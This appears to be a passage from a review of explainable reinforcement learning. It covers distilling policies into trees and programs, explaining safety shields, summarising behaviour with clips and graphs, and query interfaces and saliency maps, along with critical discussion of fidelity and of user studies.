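| Decision tree | Crowded? If yes, hall; if no, corridor | Input variables |
| Program | `if people_in_corridor - people_in_hall > 3: hall` | Input variables, sometimes an outline of the program |
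| Logic rules | `hall :- crowded(corridor)` | A vocabulary of conditions |
| Concept bottleneck | Camera image → number of people → route | Concepts and a way to detect them |

Programs can do arithmetic and use past observations, so they are more expressive than plain trees but harder to search for. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) narrows the search with a sketch, an outline that a person writes and the computer completes. For a simulated racing car, the sketch was a set of standard engineering controllers with conditions for switching between them. The computer filled in the conditions and numbers by looking for a program whose actions were close to those of a trained network. The resulting rule for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track. Without the sketch, the computer searched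 for twelve hours and found no program that could finish a lap.

Kohler and colleagues' INTERPRETER system distils a network into a tree and converts the tree into Python code, without needing a sketch. The tree's tests can compare two variables, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, whereas a plain tree would need many thresholds to approximate that comparison. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat the networks they were distilled from on 6 of 8 Atari games and came close on the other two, but they failed to control two of the simulated walking robots.

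People can also edit the code. According to the manual of Seaquest, a submarine game, players should rescue divers, but the agent earns points mainly by shooting enemies. The networks and the programs distilled from them therefore rarely bring a diver to the surface. Adding one line that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver raised the share of runs that saved at least one diver from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

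Logic rules are useful when a task involves many objects, because one rule can apply to all of them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record what agents do and search for the shortest set of rules that reproduces it. According to one rule, a warehouse robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf that needs delivering is at most one cell to the north.

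A concept bottleneck is a stage inside the agent where everything it uses to make a decision must be a named quantity, such as an object's position or the distance between two objects. People can then see which of these quantities the decision rules use.

According to Kohler and colleagues, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) used a concept-bottleneck agent to show that Pong agents can rely on the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two heights have a correlation of 99.9 per cent because the opponent follows the ball closely, so agents that use this shortcut still score well in the normal game. When Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that the opponent stays still after returning the ball, many agents began to fail.

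Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by hiding the opponent and retraining. INTERPRETER's Pong program had the same flaw, since one of its six tests used the opponent's height. Editing the program to use the ball's height instead stopped it from failing in the modified game, and it still played the normal game as well as before.

### When the surrogate and the network disagree

The main objection to distillation is that the surrogate may differ from the network in the situations that matter. Fidelity, the closeness of the match, is commonly measured by how often the two choose the same action. This measure can be misleading. Suppose the corridor is crowded on only 1 trip in 100. The surrogate "always take the corridor" then agrees with the robot 99 per cent of the time and loses only 0.11 of return per trip. But anyone who used it to predict what the robot does in a crowd would be wrong.

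The toy version of Pong is a real example. The tree and the network both had perfect scores, but the network did not lose in the case the verifier found. Someone reading the tree as an explanation would have blamed the network for a fault it didn't have. (The network may have had other faults, since the authors had no way of checking it.)

A surrogate can also perform better than the network. Verma and colleagues' program was slower than its network on the two training tracks, taking about 62 seconds a lap against the network's 54 on one and 159 against 110 on the other. On four new tracks, however, the program finished every race and the network crashed every time. When faults blocked the engine-speed and position sensors half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on one track before crashing, while the network drove 21. These results are a good reason to prefer the program as a driver,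 but they also mean it is a poor guide to what the network will do on a new track.

Fidelity can be low in more complicated tasks. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules supported the action an agent took. In the warehouse task this rose during training from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent, so even at the end the rules left most actions unexplained. The rules worked best for picking up and putting down shelves. Movements were harder to capture because an agent can often reach the same place in several ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once. The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't penalise rules that support other actions as well.

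The best reply to the objection is to replace the network with the surrogate and let it control the agent. The readable policy is then the one the agent follows. Verma and colleagues take this approach. It also makes VIPER's proofs useful, since a proof about a tree does not apply to the network it came from. The remaining question is how much performance the agent loses without the network.

### The price of readability

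*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Expert networks were distilled into about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees that ask about one variable at a time, decision trees that can combine variables in a question, and very small neural networks.

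Having people read 40,000 policies was impractical, so the researchers used two proxies for reading effort. They measured the time a computer takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes, for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each calculation spelled out. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements regardless of size.

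Trees took less time than small neural networks to choose an action, because they follow only one path through the tree. But a small network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No type of policy was best across tasks. A small neural network gave the best balance of return and readability in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, while a tree did so in Pong. In LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without lowering their return, and in Pong only the relatively simple ones reached the target score. But none of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables compared with Pong's 20. The number of state variables was also the best predictor of how long a good policy took to choose an action.

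The study partly supports VIPER's design. Surrogates that learned only from the network's runs did worse than those that also learned from their own runs, and the weighted version did best on the Atari games.

I think the two measures are reasonable for comparing the amount of calculation in a policy, but they don't capture whether a person knows what the variables mean. Renaming `ball_height` to `s17` makes a program shorter and no slower, but much harder to understand. In the 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program above three alternatives, but they were a small group of specialists judging one easy game.

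Large trees can also be easy to check one decision at a time but hard to understand as a whole policy. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree chooses each action after at most 16 tests, so a patient person can check any single move. Hardly anyone could read all 769 nodes and describe the strategy, though, which is what a global explanation is supposed to make possible. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to get a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

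One remedy is to fix the tree's size first and then find the best policy that fits. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER does significantly worse than their method under such a limit, because a tree trained to imitate a network uses part of its limited size on states it will never reach. For example, a robot that always takes the hall needs no questions about what to do in the corridor, but a tree that imitates a network that uses the corridor may use some of its few questions there.

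Another approach is to divide the states into regions and use a simple formula in each. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) does this by placing reference points among the states. Each state belongs to the region of its nearest point, and each region has its own linear formula for the action. The method adds points where the surrogate's actions have low Q-values according to the original agent. The table compares average returns over 20 runs.

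| Task | Return of network | Return of surrogate | Number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 |

Placing the points at random gave similar returns on the two easier tasks but took two to three times as many formulas. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, random placement needed 364 formulas and did worse, with a return of 195.1.

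For MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the surrogate is easy to follow. In one run with three formulas, the one for the upper part of the hill applied full force forwards. The surrogate for BipedalWalker is harder to follow because the task has 24 state variables and 4 actions, so 117 formulas contain more than 11,000 numbers. The method also looks for low Q-values, whereas VIPER looks for large differences from the network's action. The method may therefore add formulas in states where every action is bad and a better imitation would not help.

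### Explaining the safety limits instead

People who mainly care about safety may not need to read the whole policy. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network as it is and explains its shield, a separate program that blocks actions whose risk is too high. The risk of an action is the chance of an accident if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. If the robot's risk limit were 0.1, the shield would block the crowded corridor, where the risk is 0.3, and allow both routes when the corridor is empty.

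The explanation comes in layers. One tree classifies states as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. In a critical state, where some actions are acceptable and others are not, another tree shows which are which and why. A user who still wonders why an action is blocked can see the likely sequences of events leading from it to an accident.

In the largest test, driving on a three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree representing the whole table had 555 nodes. Splitting it into layers gave a top tree with 57 nodes and lower trees with about 45 on average, so a user would read around 100 nodes at most for one situation. The top tree reproduces the shield's categories exactly, which avoids the fidelity problem, but the shield is only as good as the model of the world used to compute it. The study measured tree size but did not test whether users understood the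 trees.

This approach leaves part of the strategy unexplained. For the robot, it would show that both routes are allowed when the corridor is empty, but not that the robot prefers the corridor.

### Where readable inputs come from

All these methods need inputs that people can understand, which a camera doesn't provide. A rule that starts with "if the corridor is crowded" depends on something that can recognise a crowd. If a neural network does this and misses people in poor light, the robot will enter a crowded corridor even though its rule looks sensible.

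The experiments mostly avoid the problem. INTERPRETER gets object positions from the Atari game's memory, and Veronese and colleagues write their conditions by hand. Bastani and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for safety-critical systems, since proving anything about such systems usually requires a model with named variables. In other cases, neural networks that detect objects could supply the variables. People could then read how the agent uses the objects, but not how it recognises them.

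Someone also has to choose the right variables. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no readable policy can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. Including every variable makes the policy harder to find and read, although some of the excess is easy to remove. INTERPRETER cut Seaquest's list from 172 variables to 54 by dropping those that never change.

A missing variable can also hide a flaw. In Pong, VIPER's network played from the full screen, but the inputs to its decision tree did not include the opponent's paddle. If the network had relied on that paddle, the tree would have had to imitate those moves using the ball, and a reader of the tree would not have seen the flaw.

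## The overall strategy shown by examples and queries

People can also learn an agent's strategy by watching it act. This doesn't require a readable policy or a list of named variables, but it takes time. A recording of a self-driving car may include an hour in a traffic jam, and most viewers will give up before anything interesting happens. Researchers have therefore tried picking out the most useful moments, condensing many runs into a diagram, and letting people ask for what they want to know. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) lists demonstrations as one of three main types of global explanation, along with readable representations and logical rules.

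### Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that later work often uses as a baseline. It treats a state as important if, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong action there would cost a lot:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, while missing one of several equivalent turns in a city hardly matters, so the exit gets a higher score. (VIPER weights its training examples by essentially the same gap.)

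The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and computes $I(s)$ at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. Once it has five, it adds a new state only if that state is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then removes. Each clip is 40 states long and ends 10 states after the important one, so viewers mostly see what led up to it. A minimum interval between clips prevents them from overlapping.

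If the most important states are all similar, the clips will be too. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary unless a similar state is more important. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man with different skill. Participants watched summaries of the agents and chose which agent would play on their behalf. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, while others contained random clips or the first clips from the agent's runs. Participants were significantly more likely to choose the better player after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which they also rated as more helpful. The diversity variant improved their choices further.

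This is good evidence that the clips help people judge skill, though a viewer can tell a strong player from a weak one without being able to describe how either plays. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly notes that earlier user studies dealt mainly with how proficient an agent seemed and whether people should trust it.

### What the critical moments leave out

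As with VIPER, the delivery robot's gap is 11 when the corridor is crowded and 1.5 otherwise, so HIGHLIGHTS ranks the crowded states higher. If one trip in five is crowded, the robot meets about ten crowds in 50 simulated trips, more than enough to fill five clips. Every clip then shows the robot taking the hall, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that it always does, although it takes the corridor on 80 per cent of its trips.

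HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does better here because, once the summary contains a crowded scene, a new crowded scene can replace that one but not a clip of the empty corridor. The viewer sees both routes but still can't tell how often the robot uses each.

A summary also depends on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. For example, a robot that has never hit anyone might have estimates that ignore collisions. It would value the corridor at 16 and the hall at 12 with or without a crowd, so the gap would always be 4. HIGHLIGHTS would not prioritize scenes with a crowd, even though that is where the robot is dangerous.

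Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is also sensitive to the number of possible actions. If the robot could also drive down a staircase, with a Q-value of −100, every state beside the stairs would have a gap of more than 100. Those states would fill the summary even if the robot would never choose the stairs. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which summarises where two agents disagree, uses a baseline that takes the gap between the best and second-best actions. This removes the staircase problem but creates another, because the gap is zero when two actions are equally good, even if a third is fatal.

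Clips can show only situations the agent has reached. Saulières describes a method by Rupprecht and colleagues that generates new states with a neural network. A user can ask for Atari screens in which the agent gives a high Q-value to some action, then judge whether that action makes sense there. Clips also don't show which parts of a scene the agent responded to, so Huber and colleagues combined them with saliency maps.

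### Teaching through examples and mistakes

Another way to choose examples is by what a viewer can infer from them. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, builds on earlier work that treats the viewer as someone trying to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as steps taken or mud crossed, and the viewer has to estimate the weights $w$. If the agent takes one route when another was available, the weights must satisfy

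$$w^\top(\mu^{*} - \mu') \ge 0$$

where $\mu^{*}$ lists the expected feature totals for the agent's route and $\mu'$ lists them for the alternative. Each demonstration therefore rules out some of the weights the viewer might have believed in.

Suppose a viewer knows the delivery robot's collision chances but not the loss $C$ from a collision, measured in steps. The hall takes four more steps than the corridor, so a clip of the robot choosing the hall when the corridor is crowded implies that $0.3C \ge 4$, or that $C$ is at least about 13. A clip of it choosing the corridor when empty implies that $0.05C \le 4$, so $C$ is at most 80. The true value is 50 (the penalty of 30 plus the lost delivery reward of 20). A summary made up only of crowded scenes would give the viewer just the lower limit.

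Narayan tested whether people learn more about robot policies if they also see mistakes, because school pupils who explain and correct wrong answers in mathematics tend to remember more later. Participants learned about two robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivers packages, and the other could ride a skateboard to save energy. After watching correct demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route in new situations. A second group did the same and explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave the right route with their reasons. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when the robot would go around it.

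The results do not show that mistakes help. Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned for a second one 24 to 36 hours later. The data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. On average, the two groups that gave explanations got more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer right, but the difference was far from significant ($p = 0.59$). Narayan suggests that the methods improve retention, but groups of 8 to 12 people provide only weak evidence for this.

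Of the 25 people who had to give written explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about the robot's rewards and costs, while only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot's routes better. This supports the assumption behind the method, although people who are good at the task may be more likely to reason that way.

### Drawing the strategy as a graph

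A policy graph covers many runs in one picture. It groups similar states into abstract states, draws each as a node, and connects them with arrows that show the agent's actions and how often each leads to the next node. Topin and Veloso proposed graphs of this kind in 2019. For the delivery robot, a useful graph might contain these arrows:

| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork, corridor crowded | Hall | Delivered (100%) |
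| At the fork, corridor empty | Corridor | Delivered (95%), collision (5%) |

The grouping greatly affects how the robot's choices appear. If the graph had a single node for "at the fork", it would show the robot taking the corridor 80 per cent of the time and the hall 20 per cent. Both figures would be right, but the robot would seem to choose at random.

CAPS, a method for building such graphs, starts with a list of descriptions supplied by users and up to 500 steps from the agent's runs. A clustering algorithm arranges the states into a hierarchy of groups. CAPS then chooses a level of detail that keeps the transitions accurate and the graph readable, and labels each group in English.

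*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS to show risk. It trains two extra networks, one to estimate future reward and the other the future cost of breaking safety rules. Each node displays the averages of these estimates over its states. If a separate safety policy can take over from the agent, the arrows also show which policy made most of the decisions.

Averaging can hide the same things that grouping does. The delivery robot's own choices carry no risk in a crowd and a 5 per cent risk otherwise. A node that merged these two situations would show a 4 per cent risk, which is wrong for both.

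Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on an agent that steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. Sometimes an attacker replaced the agent's actions with harmful ones. In each of three studies, 90 people saw one kind of explanation and answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

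| Explanation | Under attack, unprotected | Under attack, with a safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk at single steps | 48.1 | 68.9 |
| Graph alone (CAPS) | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Graph with reward and risk (xSRL) | 60.4 | 77.4 |

The graph seems to account for most of the benefit. Adding reward and risk made no difference for the unprotected agent and a difference of less than four percentage points for the protected ones. People judged which of two agents was safer about as well with the plain graph as with the full version. They had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed and the protected one succeeded, so they may not have needed either graph for that question.

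Despite these scores, the graphs often failed to predict what the agents would do. Over about 2,000 steps, they predicted the original agent's action 63 per cent of the time when nobody was attacking it. For the three agents with safety methods, this fell to between 32 and 34 per cent.

Developers may get more out of these graphs. Shefin and colleagues used a graph to find the states where the agent was most at risk, then attacked it in those states. At an attack rate of 50 per cent, the agent's safety score fell by about 72 per cent. They then added a shield that handed control to a safety policy in risky states, which made the agent much safer under the same attack. For this purpose, a graph only has to identify the risky states correctly.

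### Asking when, what and why not

The designer decides what people see in both clips and graphs. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that instead lets people ask about a robot's behaviour and answers in words. It works with hand-written controllers as well as policies learned from rewards, because it relies on a record of behaviour.

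One of their examples is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. The system logs the robot's states and actions, and describes each state with predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. Suppose there are three predicates and the log looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part in view | Already inspected | Belt moving | Most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Inspect (38 of 40 times) |
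| Yes | No | No | Inspect (9 of 10) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wait (35 of 35) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wait (12 of 12) |
| No | No | Yes | Wait (60 of 60) |
| No | No | No | Wait (20 of 20) |

To answer "When do you inspect?", the system finds the states where inspecting is the most common action, which are the first two rows. It then looks for the shortest logical formula that covers these rows and excludes the others. Written out in full, the two rows are

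$$(\text{view} \wedge \neg\text{inspected} \wedge \text{moving}) \vee (\text{view} \wedge \neg\text{inspected} \wedge \neg\text{moving})$$

The belt makes no difference, so this simplifies to $\text{view} \wedge \neg\text{inspected}$. Each predicate comes with a phrase, and the phrases are combined into the answer "I inspect when a part is in view and I have not already inspected it."

The question "What do you do when the belt is stopped?" works in the opposite direction, from a condition to actions. The system selects the states that match the condition, groups them by the action the robot most often takes in each, and describes each group. When the belt is stopped, the robot inspects a part if one is in view and new to it, and otherwise waits.

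To answer "Why didn't you inspect that part?", the system starts from the robot's current state and searches for the most similar states in which it would have inspected the part. If the current state is the third row, the closest match is the first row, which differs only in whether the robot has already inspected the part, so the system gives that difference as its answer. An operator who knows that the part is new can then tell that the robot's record of inspected parts is wrong. Hayes and Shah present this kind of diagnosis by non-experts as one of the system's main uses.

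In three of the 50 cases in the first two rows, the robot waited when the simplified answer implies that it would inspect. A factory manager may care more about those three missed parts than about the general rule.

The formula also describes what happens together in the log, which may not be what causes the robot to act. If the delivery robot's corridor is crowded only between nine and ten, "the corridor is crowded" and "it is between nine and ten" fit the log equally well. The system could truthfully report that the robot takes the hall between nine and ten, and the user still wouldn't know what the robot would do if a crowd appeared at noon.

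In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built a visual interface called PolicyExplainer for similar questions. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent and uses the tree to answer them. For "why", it uses the tests on the path to the chosen action. For "why not", it compares the features behind the chosen action with those behind the alternative. For "when", it shows the three most general conditions that lead to the action.

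One of their agents recommends HIV drugs based on measurements such as the number of infected cells. In an example from the interface, four features explain why it recommends giving no drugs. Only one of them also matters for the alternative, a protease drug.

In tests on this and two robot tasks, non-experts trusted the agents more and understood them better with PolicyExplainer than with text from Hayes and Shah's method. As with any surrogate, the answers can be wrong where the tree differs from the agent. Limiting the "when" answer to three conditions keeps the display manageable, as the researchers whom Mishra and colleagues consulted wanted, but it may omit a rare reason for giving a drug.

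### Asking to see an example

ASQ-IT, a system by Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), answers queries with video clips. The user fills in a form describing how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should happen in between. For a simulated car, the user might request clips in which it starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

The system turns the form into a formula in temporal logic, which has symbols for how things change over time. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the next step, and $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ means that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true. A request for clips in which some condition $c$ holds all the way from the start to the end becomes

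$$(\text{start} \wedge c) \wedge X(c\ U\ \text{end})$$

The program reads through a recording until it finds the end of a matching clip, then reads backwards to find the beginning. It reads the recording at most twice.

Amitai and colleagues settled on a form with menus because people's free-text requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague. In a usability study, 38 members of the public matched requests to clips and descriptions. They did better than chance on all six questions, and about 90 per cent answered correctly on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

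In the more demanding test, thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered a fault in the car's driving. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to cause a crash. The students watched two clips of the fault, guessed the trigger, and then checked their guesses. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

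| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right trigger among their first guesses | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Gave the right trigger as their final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses but often abandoned them. Three of the five rejected the right trigger in favour of a more general answer that was only partly correct. The clips tended to show the moments close to a crash without the event that had triggered it, and participants could not request the clips they needed to test their guesses. One complained that "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". ASQ-IT users could request clips of the car above another one in a different lane and check whether it still misbehaved.

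The groups were very small, so the difference in final answers could be due to chance, and one of the system's developers interviewed every participant. A difference is plausible, though, because testing a suspicion requires particular clips, and HIGHLIGHTS selects clips without any input about what the viewer suspects. Amitai and colleagues suggest using HIGHLIGHTS for a first impression and ASQ-IT for the details.

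ASQ-IT can only retrieve clips from its library. One participant wanted to challenge the car to reach a certain lane, hoping to see it fail, and the interviewer explained that the system shows only clips in which the requested behavior happened. Likewise, a request to see the delivery robot in the crowded corridor would return nothing, because its runs never go there.

### Questions and summaries in everyday language

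Language models can let users ask questions without forms or predicates. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), users type questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model chooses an explanation tool and its settings based on the question, and another describes the tool's output in words. If a user asks about a different way of running the tanks, such as "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?", one model writes code for the alternative, a second checks that the code matches the request, and a third suggests corrections when something goes wrong.

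With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the system chose the right type of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions. With the smallest model tested and no examples, it did so for 85 per cent. These figures measure the choice of tool, not whether the answers were correct. Kim and colleagues assessed the written explanations by discussing examples and did not score them. The system explains only particular decisions, and they leave questions about the policy as a whole to future work.

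*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's whole policy. The agents move around small grid worlds, opening doors and avoiding lava. A simple program turns what the agent observes and does at each step into sentences, such as a description of nearby objects followed by "move forward". The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives 50 runs in this form and writes a summary. It does this ten times, and the system picks one summary, avoiding both the most typical, which would tend to be vague, and the most unusual.

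To check the language model's summaries, six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own, with three students assessing each agent. On average, the model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, with partial matches counting as half. The students then judged the model's points that they hadn't mentioned themselves. Overall, 82 per cent of the model's points were correct by the same scoring. All three students assessing one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

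Admoni and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, or made-up claims, were rare. They may be right, because a point the students rejected could be true but not visible in a short video. But the accepted points have the same limitation, because the students compared the text with their impression of a video, and nobody counted how often the agent did what the text claims. If a summary says an agent turns towards the nearest key, one could count how often it does so in the recorded runs. Encouragingly, the summary of an agent that acted at random described its behaviour as unstructured, without attributing a strategy to it.

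A study of 192 people also compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. About three quarters preferred the text. However, when people had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents. For one agent, though, those who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

Some of the praise for the text is a reason for caution. One participant had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that "The summary explains why." The language model was given only a description of the task, descriptions of what the agent observed and did, and the agent's rewards. It had no access to the agent's network or Q-values, so any reason it gave for a turn was a guess based on the agent's behaviour.

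## Why this action: which observations mattered

To get closer to the reason an agent turned left, researchers hide or change part of what it observes and measure how its output changes. If they only watched the agent, they could guess the reason but not check the guess. For an image input, the result is usually a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that affect the output most. For a list of named features, such as whether the corridor is crowded, each feature gets a number showing how much it affects the output.

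### Blurring the screen piece by piece

The simplest saliency maps use gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. They are quick to compute but often hard to read, because tiny changes to pixels need not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur instead. For each location $(i,j)$ in a frame $I$, their method mixes the frame with a blurred copy $A$:

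$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at the chosen location and fades to zero around it, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain. Covering it with a grey square would hide it but also add a new object with its own edges.

The network then processes both versions, and the method scores the location by how much the output changed:

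$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac12 \lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac12 \left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. The first formula produces a map for the policy, and the second produces one for the value estimate. To save time, the method tests only every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 locations for an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarges the result.

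Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on agents whose reasons they knew. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents had random values in the same pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the agents given hints relied on them. This is good evidence that the method can find a region that matters.

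Greydanus and colleagues' conclusions about ordinary play are less secure. While a Pong agent lined up a shot that its opponent couldn't return, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's predictability. The map is consistent with that, but testing it would require changing the game to see whether the shot still works, much as changing the opponent exposed the Pong agents that relied on its paddle.

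The maps were also useful for debugging. Some weak Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the corridors and ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward. Being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, which left the agents no direct penalty to learn from.

### Keeping only what matters for the chosen action

A blur can change the scores of actions other than the one being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part, but removing it makes White's position worse overall, so earlier methods mark it as important. They can also mark a black pawn on c6 as important, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

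Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both effects. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how much the preference for the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when a feature is removed, turning state $s$ into $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

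If every Q-value falls by the same amount, $P$ stays the same, so the queen scores zero. Next, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and measures how far the preferences among the others have shifted. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, and combines the two results:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

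$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and smaller if they don't. The score $S$ is the harmonic mean, which is low when either part is low. Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 3 and the other two moves each have a Q-value of 1.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Fall in chosen move's Q-value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
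| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues uses the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, which can't distinguish the queen from the knight. SARFA can, but it still gives the pawn a fairly high score because $D_{KL}$ cannot get very large with only two other moves. In a real position with dozens of legal moves, $K$ can fall much further.

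Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three strong players which pieces mattered for that move. SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the two earlier methods. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which is roughly the chance that a piece the experts marked gets a higher score than one they didn't. Removing an irrelevant piece from each board left this figure unchanged.

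Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the test measures agreement with people. If an agent found the right move for a strange reason, an accurate map would score badly. The experiment also used Stockfish, a chess program that the paper describes as searching ahead with a heuristic evaluation, so the result may not carry over to agents trained by reward.

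Huber and colleagues provide more direct support for focusing on the chosen action. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the network learned, this should change the map a lot. Greydanus's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most influence on the decision. The maps changed much more once Huber and colleagues altered the formula to measure only the chosen action.

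Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square, because it works by removing things. If the delivery robot chooses a corridor because nobody is there, SARFA has no one to remove from the picture. SARFA also tests one feature at a time. If two cameras both show the crowd, hiding either one may leave the robot's choice unchanged, and both would then score zero.

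### Testing what people read into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. Among 90 papers, it found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also suggested an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

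Some claims were hard to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. One of the three tested claims was Annasamy and Sycara's suspicion that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet next to a path the agent had taken in training. The agent didn't collect it and carried on with the moves from training.

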